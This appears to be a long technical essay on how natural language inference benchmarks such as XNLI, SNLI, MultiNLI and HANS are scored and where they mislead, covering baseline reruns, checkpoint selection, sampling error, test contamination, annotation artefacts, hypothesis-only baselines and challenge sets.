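*EuroBERT* (Boizard, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues, 2025) tests multilingual encoders of several sizes under one procedure. Its averages cover ten of the XNLI languages and leave out Greek, Bulgarian, Thai, Swahili and Urdu.

| Model | Parameters | Average over ten languages |
|---|---|---|
| XLM-R base | 280 million | 74.1 |
| mGTE | 305 million | 75.8 |
| EuroBERT, small | 210 million | 76.6 |
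| mDeBERTa | 280 million | 79.5 |
| XLM-R large | 560 million | 81.7 |
| EuroBERT, medium | 610 million | 81.9 |
| XLM-R, largest | 3.5 billion | 83.7 |
| EuroBERT, large | 2.1 billion | 84.1 |

Size explains most of this order, though with diminishing returns. The largest XLM-R has about six times as many parameters as XLM-R large and scores 2 points higher. The large EuroBERT scores 0.4 points higher than the largest XLM-R, but both are in the top group according to the paper's significance tests.

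mDeBERTa is the exception, 5.4 points above XLM-R base at the same size. In pre-training it learns to spot tokens that a second network has swapped in, instead of filling in hidden ones. This seems to suit classification and to ruin the model for search. On MIRACL, a multilingual search benchmark, it scored 37.5 and XLM-R base 85.4. Marone and colleagues left models of this type out of their main comparisons for that reason. It is a fair decision for a general-purpose encoder, but it means that mmBERT's lead on XNLI is a lead over a field without what may be the best entailment model of its size.

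Boizard and colleagues faced the same trade-off when developing EuroBERT. In short experimental runs, adding code and mathematics to the training text improved search but lowered XNLI accuracy, while hiding fewer tokens late in training raised XNLI accuracy but made search worse. They settled on a compromise. An encoder can therefore score lower on XNLI because its developers chose to improve its performance on another task.

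Across all fifteen languages, mmBERT base reached 77.1%, against 74.6% for XLM-R base in the same tests. The newest of these encoders is MrBERT, from March 2026. On the seven XNLI languages in MrBERT's training data, Tamayo and colleagues report 81.26% for MrBERT, 80.54% for mmBERT and 78.25% for XLM-R base. Base-sized encoders have clearly improved, but they still trail the larger XLM-R large from 2019, whose original scores average 84.3% over those seven languages.

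Large language models hardly appear in this record because their developers rarely test them on entailment. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) reports that GPT-3 was the only major model up to then to be released with an entailment score, which covered only one part of one test set. The paper also mentions low XNLI scores for GPT-3.5, a model now several generations old.

### One model, four scores

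Four different averages for XLM-R base appear above. The last column of the table below gives its original score, recomputed over the languages each later paper used.

| Source of the score | Languages | Reported average | Original scores, same languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLM-R paper | 15 | 76.2 | 76.2 |
| mmBERT paper | 15 | 74.6 | 76.2 |
| EuroBERT paper | 10 | 74.1 | 77.7 |
| MrBERT paper | 7 | 78.25 | 80.0 |

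The highest of the four reported figures, 78.25%, is a poor result. In the XLM-R paper, the same model scores 85.8 in English, 79.7 in French, 80.7 in Spanish, 78.7 in German, 77.5 in Greek, 79.6 in Bulgarian and 78.1 in Russian. The mean is 80.0%, which is 1.8 points higher than the model's result in the MrBERT tests. All three later teams measured lower accuracy for XLM-R base than its developers did.

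This matters because XLM-R base is the baseline that new models are meant to beat. mmBERT's 77.1% is 2.5 points above the rerun but only 0.9 above the original score. MrBERT's lead shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.3. The small EuroBERT leads by 2.5 points in its own paper but is 1.1 points below the original XLM-R base scores for the same ten languages. Comparing models within one paper is normally right, because only the model changes, but when a baseline falls well short of its published score, the procedure may suit the new model better than the old one.

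The gap between a model's original scores and its scores in later tests varies by model, so a reader cannot correct for it by adding a constant. In the EuroBERT tests, XLM-R base scored 3.6 points below its original results, while XLM-R large scored only 0.4 points below.

The fine-tuning procedure probably explains some of this. Boizard and colleagues made 10,000 updates with 32 pairs each, or 320,000 pairs in total. That is less than one pass through MultiNLI, whereas three passes are common. The paper also does not state the training language for XNLI, although it specifies English for a paraphrase task and all languages for a product-review task.

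Some of the scores suggest that the team used the translated pairs. The larger version of ModernBERT, an English encoder, scored 76.1% in Chinese, which would be remarkable if it had learned the task only from English pairs. The small EuroBERT scored 70.6% in Hindi in its own paper but 60.6% when Marone and colleagues fine-tuned it, even though their version scored slightly higher in English (84.7% against 83.5%). If this guess is right, the EuroBERT figures belong with the translation-trained rows of the first table, not the zero-shot ones.

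Even the ranking of the models can change from one set of tests to another. The small EuroBERT beats XLM-R base in the EuroBERT paper. In the mmBERT paper, it averages 71.9% on the ten languages it was trained on, while XLM-R base averages 74.6% on all fifteen, including the difficult ones that EuroBERT's average leaves out. mGTE, another recent encoder, is 1.7 points above XLM-R base in the EuroBERT tests and slightly below it in the other two. mmBERT's advantage has been more consistent. It beat XLM-R base by 2.5 points in its developers' tests and by 2.3 in the Barcelona tests. A gap that two laboratories find independently is much better evidence than either laboratory's averages.

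### Choosing which result to report

Developers who fine-tune a model get many candidate results from different checkpoints, learning rates and random seeds. The rule they use to choose among them affects the score.

The strictest rule for choosing a checkpoint allows only English development pairs, which Keung and colleagues found to be a poor guide for some languages. Looser rules allow pairs in the test languages. In the XLM-R paper, choosing a separate checkpoint for each language instead of one for all raised XLM-100's average accuracy from 70.7% to 71.3%.

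In the table for that comparison, the fifteen scores in the row for separate checkpoints average 70.7% and those in the other row average 71.3%, but the printed averages are the other way round. Presumably somebody swapped the two rows or the two averages. The text says that separate checkpoints do better, which is more plausible because choosing a checkpoint for each language should do at least as well on the development pairs. However, readers cannot tell from the table how much each language gained.

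The loosest rule is to choose settings by the same score that will be reported. Marone and colleagues did this, selecting the best result for each model and task "in an oracle fashion". They had either 28 or 35 settings to choose from, as the paper mentions four options for the number of epochs but lists five.

Reporting the best of many results inflates a score even when all the settings are equally good. For 28 independent, normally distributed results, the expected maximum is about two standard deviations above the mean. If chance gave the results a standard deviation of half a point, the reported score would be about one point too high. Every model's score in the paper was chosen this way, so comparisons between models are distorted less than the scores themselves. Even with this advantage, XLM-R base scored below its original average.

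Random seeds determine the starting values of the new classifier and the order of the training pairs. The published XLM-R scores are averages over five seeds, which is good practice, but the paper does not give the spread. Keung and colleagues' ten runs of mBERT give a rough idea of it. Their accuracy in Thai covered a range of 4.3 points. Ten draws from a normal distribution span about 3.1 standard deviations on average, so one standard deviation was perhaps 1.4 points. The mean of five such runs would still have a standard error of

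$$\frac{1.4}{\sqrt{5}} \approx 0.6 \text{ points}.$$

An average over fifteen languages should be steadier, provided that a seed which is unlucky in Thai is not unlucky everywhere.

Small changes in pre-training have effects of a similar size. Tamayo and colleagues trained three versions of MrBERT that differed in the last phase, when two of them learned to work with parts of the network removed. With the full network, the three scored 80.89%, 81.26% and 81.94% on XNLI. This spread is larger than MrBERT's 0.7-point lead over mmBERT.

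### Sampling error

Even a model with no randomness in it would score differently on a different set of test pairs. If a model labels a share $p$ of all possible pairs correctly and the test contains $n$ independent pairs, the 95% margin on its accuracy is about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} .$$

The XNLI test set has 5,010 pairs in each language. At 81% accuracy, the 95% margin of error is $1.96\sqrt{0.81 \times 0.19 / 5010} = 0.011$, or 1.1 points either way.

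The margin of error is much larger on small test sets. GLUE, a collection of English language-understanding tests, includes a set of pairs from the early RTE challenges. The development portion of that set has only 277 pairs, so each pair is worth 0.36 points, and the margin of error at 80% accuracy is 4.7 points. In the mmBERT paper, XLM-R base scores 78.7% on this set and the small EuroBERT scores 78.3%, a difference of one correct answer (218 against 217).

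The formula assumes independent pairs, and XNLI's pairs come in threes. Its 5,010 test pairs use only 1,670 premises, each with three hypotheses. A model that misreads a premise, perhaps because of an obscure idiom, may well get more than one of its three pairs wrong. Suppose that right and wrong answers on the same premise have a correlation of $\rho$. The margin then grows by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1 + (3-1)\rho} .$$

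If $\rho$ is 0.2, a value chosen for illustration, the margin rises from 1.1 points to 1.3. If a model always gets all three right or all three wrong, $\rho$ is 1 and the margin is 1.9 points, the same as for 1,670 independent pairs.

The fifteen languages cause a similar problem on a larger scale. Multiplying 5,010 by 15 gives 75,150 test pairs, and treating them as independent would shrink the margin on the average to 0.3 points. But they are the same 5,010 questions fifteen times over. If a hypothesis is ambiguous in English, it is probably ambiguous in Greek as well, and the Greek label is only a copy of the English one. With a correlation of $r$ between a model's results on two translations of a pair, and similar accuracy in each language, the margin on the average is the single-language margin multiplied by

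$$\sqrt{\frac{1 + 14r}{15}} .$$

An $r$ of 0.5 gives 0.8 points, closer to 1.1 than to 0.3. Testing in more languages shows how well a model transfers, but it adds little information about whether the English questions were unusually easy or hard.

Two models tested on the same pairs need a different calculation, because the pairs that both get right or both get wrong have no effect on the gap between them. Let $b$ be the share of pairs that only the first model gets right and $c$ the share that only the second does. The gap is $b - c$, and its margin is

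$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{b + c - (b-c)^2}{n}} .$$

Suppose two models' accuracies differ by one point on the 5,010 pairs. If only the first model is right on 8% of pairs and only the second on 7%, the margin of error is 1.1 points and the gap could be luck. If those shares are 3% and 2%, the margin is 0.6 points and the gap is probably real. The accuracies are the same distance apart in both cases, so a reader needs the models' answers to each pair to check a claimed improvement.

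Variation between seeds adds to this. For a single language, it seems reasonable to ignore gaps of less than a point unless the researchers report a paired test and several runs.

### Whether entailment tests still separate strong models

If the best models all scored about the same, more careful statistics would not make the test useful. In 2024, Madaan and colleagues checked whether they did, using six models from the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families, the largest with 405 billion parameters. All six were base models, trained to predict text but not trained further as assistants. The researchers included a few solved examples in each prompt and counted the lettered answer to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

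The evaluation used five English test sets: the development portions of SNLI and MultiNLI, and HANS, ANLI and αNLI. HANS contains pairs generated from templates to defeat simple word-matching, and ANLI contains pairs that people wrote to fool earlier models. αNLI asks which of two explanations better connects two events. XNLI was not included, but its English pairs were produced by the same procedure as MultiNLI's.

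Without solved examples in the prompt, the models did poorly on everything except αNLI. Adding one example improved scores greatly, and the gains levelled off at around ten. A low score for a large language model may therefore come from the prompt, just as a low score for an encoder may come from the fine-tuning.

With examples in the prompt, larger models beat smaller ones on four of the five datasets. Only αNLI seemed to leave little room for improvement, with the 70-billion-parameter Llama scoring around 85%. ANLI was the hardest, with no model above 70%. That figure is for base models from 2024, and models have improved too much since then for it to be treated as a limit.

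Madaan and colleagues also tested how better labels affect the gaps. They used 100 extra judgements per pair, which earlier researchers had collected for about 1,500 pairs from each of three sets. Replacing the original gold label with the majority of these judgements changed 32% of the MultiNLI labels in this selection, which seems to be harder than the full set.

| Pairs and labels | Llama 70B | Llama 405B | Gap |
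|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI, original labels | 57.7 | 64.0 | 6.4 |
| MultiNLI, majority of 100 | 67.5 | 69.7 | 2.1 |
| SNLI, original labels | 60.4 | 64.6 | 4.2 |
| SNLI, majority of 100 | 58.5 | 67.3 | 8.8 |

The larger model scored higher every time, but the new labels cut its lead by two-thirds on the MultiNLI pairs and doubled it on the SNLI pairs. So on difficult pairs, the test could still rank these two models but gave very little indication of the size of the gap between them.

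The researchers then read 40 of the 405-billion-parameter model's errors on MultiNLI and found some ambiguity in all of them. In one example, the premise is that the speaker thought working on Liddy's campaign would be better than working on Bob's, and the hypothesis is that the speaker thought they would like working on Liddy's campaign the best. The gold label is neutral, but the model answered entailment, as did 66 of the 100 annotators. Forty errors is a small sample, but if it is typical, a model near the top of MultiNLI has few clear mistakes left to correct, and disagreement between annotators limits further gains.

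Researchers have suggested comparing a model's probabilities for the three labels with the proportions of annotators who chose each one. Larger models matched the annotators more closely, but all six models tested were still much further from the annotators than two groups of annotators were from each other. This comparison could still distinguish between models when accuracy no longer does.

### Whether models have seen the test

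XNLI and its labels have been freely available online since 2018, and recent encoders are pre-trained on trillions of tokens of web text. If that text included the test pairs, a model could score well because it had memorised them.

Madaan and colleagues checked for contamination in two Llama-style models, which they trained from scratch so that they could search the training text. For each test pair, they computed the share of its tokens that lie in a run of eight tokens also found in that text. They counted pairs above some threshold as contaminated and compared accuracy on the whole set with accuracy on the remaining pairs. If memorisation raised accuracy, the score on the whole set would be higher. The difference was close to zero for both models.

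Much of MultiNLI and SNLI overlapped with the training text at low thresholds. The researchers suspect that the matches were mostly premises, which come from public sources. Seeing a premise in training doesn't help much, because the label also depends on the hypothesis. Almost every ANLI pair had some overlap, and the estimated benefit jumped at the lowest threshold, but so few clean pairs remained that the researchers attributed the jump to chance.

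This is reassuring about those two models and their training data, but only partly reassuring about multilingual encoders, because a search for eight matching tokens would miss a translation. An encoder that had seen an English test pair with its label might do better on the Thai version even if no Thai text matched. A thorough audit of XNLI would have to search for each pair in all fifteen languages and distinguish copies of the premise alone from copies that include the hypothesis and label.

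Training pairs can leak as well. About 1% or less of mmBERT's training text in each phase came from Flan, a collection of language tasks rewritten as instructions with answers. Marone and colleagues do not list the tasks. If MultiNLI is among them, mmBERT was trained on some entailment examples before fine-tuning, unlike XLM-R, which was trained on plain web text. The effect on XNLI is probably small, because fine-tuning then trains both models on all 393,000 MultiNLI pairs anyway. It could be larger on GLUE's RTE task, which has far fewer training examples.

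When Boizard and colleagues made instruction data 1.2% of the mixture in the final phase of EuroBERT's pre-training, accuracy on XNLI's development pairs was lower than without it, and they left the data out of the final model. Instruction data evidently does not always improve XNLI accuracy. But the paper does not say whether this data contained entailment pairs, so Flan may still have helped mmBERT.

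## Tests that hide part of the input

A model can label an unseen test pair correctly without working out how the two texts are related. In SNLI, MultiNLI and XNLI, the wording of the hypothesis alone often indicates the label. Researchers call such a pattern an artefact because it comes from how people made the data set. To look for artefacts, they usually hide something the task requires, such as the premise or the word order, and measure how accurate the model still is.

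### How writers leave clues

SNLI's workers wrote three hypotheses for each photograph caption, one per label. Someone who does this repeatedly will probably settle on a few quick methods. One premise described a woman selling bamboo sticks and talking to two men on a loading dock. The entailed hypothesis was that at least three people are on the dock, the neutral one was that she sells the sticks to help provide for her family, and the contradiction was that she is not taking money for them.

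Each sentence shows a habit that Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues found throughout the corpus in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (2018). For entailments, workers dropped details or made them vaguer, writing "animal" for a dog and "instrument" for a guitar. For neutral hypotheses, they added a purpose, a cause or an adjective such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used negation or an activity that rules out the one in the caption, such as "sleeping", which rules out nearly any other activity.

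These habits also affect the length of hypotheses. Half of the SNLI hypotheses with twelve or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Workers seem to have made many entailments just by deleting words from the premise, since 8.8% of entailed hypotheses contain only words that appear in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the others.

The instructions may have encouraged some of this. Their example was a scene of two dogs running through a field, with "there are animals outdoors" as the sample entailment, "some puppies are running to catch a stick" as the neutral sentence, and "the pets are sitting on a couch" as the contradiction. "Animal" and "outdoors" are both among the five words most typical of entailment in SNLI.

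### How much one word gives away

Gururangan and colleagues ranked words by pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word $w$ and a label $c$ occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

$$\text{PMI}(w, c) = \log_2 \frac{p(w, c)}{p(w)\,p(c)} .$$

Here $p(w, c)$ is the share of all hypotheses that contain the word $w$ and have the label $c$. A PMI of zero means that the word is no evidence for or against the label, and a PMI of one bit means that the two occur together twice as often as they would if they were independent.

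Suppose a test set has 300 hypotheses, 100 for each label, and 30 of them contain "not": 24 contradictions, three entailments and three neutral ones. Then $p(w, c)$ is 24/300 = 0.08, $p(w)$ is 0.1 and $p(c)$ is 1/3. The ratio $p(w, c) / (p(w)\,p(c))$ is 2.4, so the PMI is $\log_2 2.4$ = 1.26 bits. With three balanced labels, the highest possible PMI is $\log_2 3$ = 1.58 bits, for a word that occurs only in contradictions.

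A rule that predicts "contradiction" whenever the hypothesis contains "not" and "entailment" otherwise would get 24 contradictions and the 97 entailments without "not" right, or 121 out of 300 (40%). That is only seven points above chance, because nine in ten hypotheses don't contain the word. Clue words are even rarer in real datasets. The five words that most strongly indicate contradiction each occur in at most 3.2% of SNLI's contradictions and 7.6% of MultiNLI's, so a classifier has to combine many clues to do well.

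Very rare words are a problem for the measure, because a word that occurs once always has the maximum PMI for its label. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count. A word found in five contradictions and nowhere else then has a count of 105 for contradiction and 100 for each of the other two labels, and its PMI for contradiction falls to about 0.05 bits.

### Accuracy without the premise

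A hypothesis-only baseline is a classifier trained and tested without the premises. Gururangan and colleagues used fastText, a simple program that classifies text by its single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It labelled 67.0% of SNLI's test pairs correctly. On MultiNLI, it scored 53.9% for the kinds of text found in the training data and 52.3% for other kinds. Always choosing the most common label would have been right 34% to 35% of the time.

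In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) trained a neural classifier on the hypotheses alone from ten English data sets. On six of them, it was more accurate than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on SNLI and MultiNLI, the two sets for which workers were asked to write hypotheses. The classifier scored 69% on SNLI, where always guessing the most common label scores 34%, and about 55% on MultiNLI, where it scores 35%.

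Data sets made in other ways also contained clues to the label. One set tests paraphrase by replacing single words, which turned "That is the way the system works" into "That is the way the system creations". The bad grammar suggests the label, "not entailed", even without the premise. On a set about the roles of people and things in a sentence, the hypothesis-only classifier scored 86.6%, while the best published system, which had both texts, scored 80.6%.

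However, some of what a classifier learns from hypotheses alone is knowledge of the subject rather than an artefact. SciTail, a dataset made from school science questions, includes the hypothesis "Humans typically have 23 pairs of chromosomes", which anyone who knows some biology can judge without a premise.

The clues also vary between data sets. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) tested a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI on several other data sets. The classifier was more accurate than always choosing the most common label only on MultiNLI. Such clues can therefore raise a model's score on a test set made in the same way as its training data without helping it on others. XNLI was made using the same procedure as MultiNLI, the usual training set, so these clues may raise XNLI scores too.

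Replacing the workers with language models made the problem worse. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to three models from 2023, which wrote new hypotheses for a third of the training premises. A hypothesis-only version of BERT scored 72% on the human hypotheses, 86% on Mistral 7B's, 91% on Llama 2's and 96% on GPT-4's.

GPT-4 used the phrase "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times in a training set with about 44,500 contradictions. Proebsting and Poliak agreed with 94% of a sample of GPT-4's labels, compared with 93% for SNLI, so checking labels one at a time would not have revealed the repetition. The language models also repeated words from the examples in their instructions, such as "There" and "couch", much as the human workers seem to have done.

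### Clues that survive translation

For each language in XNLI, Conneau and colleagues listed the words that best indicate each label. A translation of "no", "not" or "never" was among the top two clues to contradiction in every language. They considered such clues unavoidable in this kind of data, and saw no reason to expect a classifier given only one of the two texts to do better than the 53% reported for MultiNLI.

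*XNLIeu* (Heredia, Etxaniz and colleagues, 2024) shows the pattern in more detail. It is a Basque version of XNLI, made by machine-translating the English pairs and having professionals correct the result. The word *ez* ("no" or "not") makes up 1.61% of the words in contradiction hypotheses, 0.58% in entailment hypotheses and 0.33% in neutral ones. Allowing for the different lengths of the hypotheses, about 64% of its occurrences are in contradictions, which corresponds to a PMI of 0.95 bits. Length also remains a clue after translation, since neutral hypotheses are the longest and entailments the shortest in both English and Basque.

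Heredia and colleagues also had Basque speakers write 621 new hypotheses and asked them to avoid habits such as negating the premise. In the new hypotheses, *ez* is only slightly more common in contradictions (0.45%) than in neutral hypotheses (0.37%), so better instructions can apparently remove the most obvious clue. Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026) report in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks* that in Hebrew, too, translated hypotheses contain more clues to the label than ones based on native texts.

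Ebrahimi, Mager and colleagues (2021) measured hypothesis-only scores for a multilingual encoder in *AmericasNLI*. They translated part of the Spanish XNLI into ten Indigenous languages of the Americas, none of which XLM-R had seen in pre-training, and tested XLM-R base with and without premises. The first two rows below and the hypothesis-only figure in the fourth are calculated from the differences listed in their appendix.

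| Test language and training | Hypothesis only | Both texts |
|---|---|---|
| English, trained on English | 62.3 | 84.6 |
| Spanish, trained on machine-translated Spanish | 62.3 | 80.8 |
| Ten languages, zero-shot from English | 33.4 | 38.5 |
| Ten languages, zero-shot after extra pre-training | 36.2 | 43.7 |
| Ten languages, translate-test | 40.2 | 40.2 |
| Ten languages, translate-train | 44.2 | 49.1 |

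The English and Spanish scores are 9 points above the 53% that Conneau and colleagues expected. The difference is most likely due to the classifier, since a pre-trained encoder can detect subtler patterns than a program that counts words.

The lower rows cast doubt on what looked like the study's most surprising result. Translate-train was the best method for the ten languages, although the machine translations were so poor that some just repeated one word. Translate-train beat zero-shot transfer by 10.6 points with the premises and by 10.9 points without them, so training on bad translations may have taught the model mainly which words in a hypothesis go with which label. Extra pre-training on the target languages added 5.2 points with the premises but only 2.8 without. With translate-test, the premises made no difference on average.

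### Shuffling the words

Another test keeps both texts but hides their word order. In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) fine-tuned several models on MultiNLI, then shuffled the words in each test pair in 100 different ways, leaving no word in its original position. One shuffled premise read "his at and metaphor the of were He operating associates n't level". RoBERTa, an English encoder, still classified the pair as a contradiction, as it had before the shuffle.

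The researchers stress that RoBERTa, whose normal accuracy was 90.6%, gave the gold label for at least one of 100 shuffles in 98.7% of the MultiNLI pairs. This figure means very little, because a program that guessed at random among the three labels would score practically 100%. Its chance of missing the gold label all 100 times is $(2/3)^{100}$. The researchers do show that RoBERTa was not guessing, because its probabilities were strongly concentrated on one label.

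A more useful figure is how often the model kept a correct answer. When RoBERTa had labelled the original pair correctly, it gave the gold label to 71% of the shuffled versions on average. Random guessing would give 33%, and a model that ignored word order completely would give 100%. The figure was 73% on *OCNLI* (2020), a dataset written in Chinese from the start, so the effect is not limited to English.

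RoBERTa's accuracy on a typical shuffled MultiNLI pair works out at about 67% when the pairs it got wrong before shuffling are included. *Masked Language Modeling and the Distributional Hypothesis* (2021) reports a similar figure, 68.1%, for a model fine-tuned on normal sentences and tested on shuffled ones. The score rose to 80.0% when the fine-tuning sentences were shuffled too. Evidently, a model can label most MultiNLI pairs correctly from the words alone, without their order.

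The same tests suggest that these models can use word order. Shuffling reduced accuracy from 94.5% to 62.2% on PAWS, a paraphrase task in which many pairs contain almost the same words in a different order. On MultiNLI, ignoring word order rarely leads to a wrong answer, and shuffling keeps every clue word, including the "n't" in the example above. Sinha and colleagues also found that training RoBERTa to give uncertain predictions on shuffled text removed the effect without reducing its normal accuracy.

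Two experts also labelled 200 shuffled pairs and scored 58% and 38%. The researchers take this as a sign that the models are not humanlike, but they used only pairs that RoBERTa had labelled correctly, so its score was 100% by design. The experts' scores show that people find the task hard, but not how much better than people RoBERTa would do on a fair sample.

### Why a low score does not prove a data set clean

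Developers of new data sets often report a low hypothesis-only score as evidence of quality. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, built two data sets to show how such a score can mislead. In the first, they copied every SNLI hypothesis three times, gave each copy a different label and replaced the premise with the name of that label. A hypothesis-only classifier can do no better than chance, because identical hypotheses have three different labels. A model that also sees the premise can read the label directly from it.

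A premise-only test would detect that trick, so their second data set has a code word in each text. When the premise contains A, B in the hypothesis means entailment, F means contradiction and D means neutral. Other code words in the premise change what B, D and F mean, so neither text alone reveals the label. A model that sees both texts can learn the nine combinations of code words and ignore the rest of the sentences.

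Real data contain milder versions of this. Feng and colleagues gave BERT each SNLI hypothesis plus the last noun of the premise, and its accuracy rose from 70.1% to 74.6%. One newly solved pair had the hypothesis "The young boy is crying" and the noun "camera". A camera does not contradict crying, but children facing a camera in SNLI's captions tend to smile. A test that hides the premise also cannot detect whether a model relies on word overlap between premise and hypothesis. *Analyzing the Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Transfer in Multilingual Language Models* (2024) suggests that this overlap may be much of what models transfer from English to other languages.

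A hypothesis-only baseline may also score poorly because its classifier is weak. One of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues used tests what a pronoun refers to, with hypotheses such as "People raise dogs because dogs are afraid of thieves". A person can reject that hypothesis without seeing a premise, and the researchers noted that this format ought to suit a hypothesis-only approach. Yet their classifier did no better than always guessing the most common label, probably because it lacked the necessary common-sense knowledge.

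Noisy labels also lower hypothesis-only scores, since no classifier could beat chance if the labels were random. *Asking Crowdworkers to Write Entailment Examples* (2020) compares several ways of collecting hypotheses. Data from the new methods had lower hypothesis-only scores than data from the standard one, but the paper warns that the new data may simply be worse.

A recent case is *SEA-NLI* (2026), a data set about Southeast Asian cultures. Two large language models had F1 scores between 77 and 88 when given both the premise and the hypothesis, and between 21 and 29 when given the hypothesis alone. Because the hypothesis-only scores are below the 33 expected from random guessing, the paper concludes that the data set is robust against simple artefacts. But the researchers apparently prompted the models without training them on SEA-NLI's hypotheses. If so, the models had no chance to learn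 which clues in the hypotheses point to the label. A model without a premise might reasonably answer "neutral" nearly every time. If the labels are balanced, always answering "neutral" gives a macro-F1 of 17, so a score in the twenties may only mean that the models mostly gave that answer.

### Whether models use the clues

Hypothesis-only baselines measure how well the hypothesis alone predicts the label. To find out how much ordinary models rely on cues in the hypothesis, Gururangan and colleagues divided the test pairs into an easy subset, which fastText had labelled correctly without the premise, and a hard subset, which it had labelled incorrectly. They then tested three models trained on both premise and hypothesis. The best scored 93.4% on SNLI's easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard ones. On MultiNLI, the figures were 87.6% and 64.1%.

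They concluded that such models rely heavily on artefacts. The gap suggests some reliance but probably exaggerates it. In the invented example above, the rule about "not" fails on the six hypotheses that contain the word but are not contradictions. Hard subsets include such pairs, in which the clues point to the wrong label, and probably also pairs with doubtful gold labels. Even so, the best model got nearly three-quarters of SNLI's hard pairs right, which it could hardly have done by following the clues fastText had learned.

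For the same reason, deleting the easy pairs does not fix the problem. Removing the 24 contradictions with "not" from the example leaves the word only in entailed and neutral hypotheses, so it then always indicates that the pair is not a contradiction.

A more direct test changes the premise and keeps the hypothesis. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, chose 300 SNLI pairs that a simple model had labelled correctly, presumably mostly with the help of clues. They rewrote each premise so that a different label became correct. One hypothesis was that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. In the original premise she was walking the ox in a lush green field, and in the new one the ox was carrying her through the Sahara.

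A RoBERTa model trained on normal SNLI pairs labelled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly, compared with 91% on the ordinary test set. A simple word-counting model scored 16% on the edited pairs. So RoBERTa usually relied on the premise, even when the hypothesis alone had previously been enough to predict the label.

The paper's title is too strong. Accuracy was 90% when the new premise changed the label from contradiction to entailment, but only 42% when it changed the label from neutral to entailment. A hypothesis with extra details looks neutral, and the model often still labelled it neutral after the new premise confirmed those details. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) reports that models that see the full input may still rely on the hypothesis, depending on the task and the data.

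Removing the premise from the input of a model that was trained with it is less informative. In *Stress Test Evaluation of Transformer-based Models in Natural Language Understanding Tasks* (2020), BERT and two similar models fell to about 35% accuracy on MultiNLI without the premise, the same as always giving the most common label. The paper takes this as a sign that the models do not exploit artefacts, but it may show only that they repeat one answer when the input is unfamiliar.

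### Why 53% cannot be subtracted

Subtracting the hypothesis-only score from a model's accuracy does not show how much of that accuracy comes from inference. For a model with 81% on XNLI, the difference is 28 points. Counting only those points as inference assumes that the model relied on clues in the hypothesis for every pair the baseline got right. Srikanth and Rudinger's edits show that this is false, because a model can use the premise even when it could have labelled the pair without it.

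Part of the 53% is also luck. Suppose the clues settle a share $k$ of the pairs and the classifier guesses the rest, with one chance in three of being right. Then

$$k + \frac{1-k}{3} = 0.53 ,$$

and $k$ is about 0.30. On this rough model, the other 23 points come from guessing.

Subtracting fastText's accuracy from the full model's does not give the share of pairs that only the full model gets right. On MultiNLI, Gururangan and colleagues' best model scored 77.0% and fastText 53.9%, a difference of 23 points. But the full model was right on 64.1% of the hard pairs, which fastText missed and which make up 46.1% of the test set. That is about 30% of the test set. The difference in accuracy is smaller because the full model also made mistakes on easy pairs, which fastText got right.

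The hypothesis-only score depends on the classifier, so there is no single figure to subtract from a model's accuracy. On the same kind of English pairs, a classifier using word counts scores 53%, the neural classifier of Poliak and colleagues scores 55% and XLM-R scores 62%. A stronger classifier might score higher.

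## Test sets built so that shortcuts fail

Srikanth and Rudinger rewrote premises so that the clues in the hypothesis pointed to the wrong label. Other researchers have built whole test sets, called challenge sets, on this principle. The designer picks a feature that usually goes with one label, writes pairs that have the feature but need a different label, and checks which label the model predicts. Ordinary test pairs rarely show whether a model is using the shortcut, because on most of them the shortcut and the correct inference lead to the same answer.

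### Full word overlap without entailment

The premise "The judge was paid by the actor" entails the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge" and contains every word of it. Swapping the two people in the premise gives "The actor was paid by the judge", which still contains every word of the hypothesis but no longer entails it. A model that predicts entailment whenever it finds full overlap gets the first pair right and the second wrong, while a model that identifies who paid whom gets both right.

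McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, generated 30,000 pairs of this kind, a set they called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). It targets three shortcuts, each a special case of the one above it:

| Shortcut | Treats as entailed | Premise and hypothesis on which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any sentence made from the premise's words | The doctor was paid by the actor. / The doctor paid the actor. |
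| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | The doctor near the actor danced. / The actor danced. |
| Constituent | Any complete grammatical unit of the premise | If the artist slept, the actor ran. / The artist slept. |

"Right for the Wrong Reasons" tests each shortcut with five templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it fails, and generates 1,000 sentence pairs from each template. The nouns and verbs were chosen to make sense in any combination. Otherwise a model could reject a hypothesis such as "The book read the student" without looking at the premise.

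MultiNLI's training data gives good reason to expect models to learn these shortcuts. Among the pairs where every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise, 2,158 are labelled as entailment and only 261 are not. In 133 of those 261, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model can classify them correctly by treating the negation as a sign of contradiction. That leaves 128 pairs, out of nearly 393,000, from which a model could learn that word overlap does not guarantee entailment.

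XNLI accuracy cannot reveal the problem. If full overlap without entailment is as rare in XNLI as in MultiNLI, about three of the 5,010 English test pairs have it, and a model that got all three wrong would lose less than a tenth of a percentage point.

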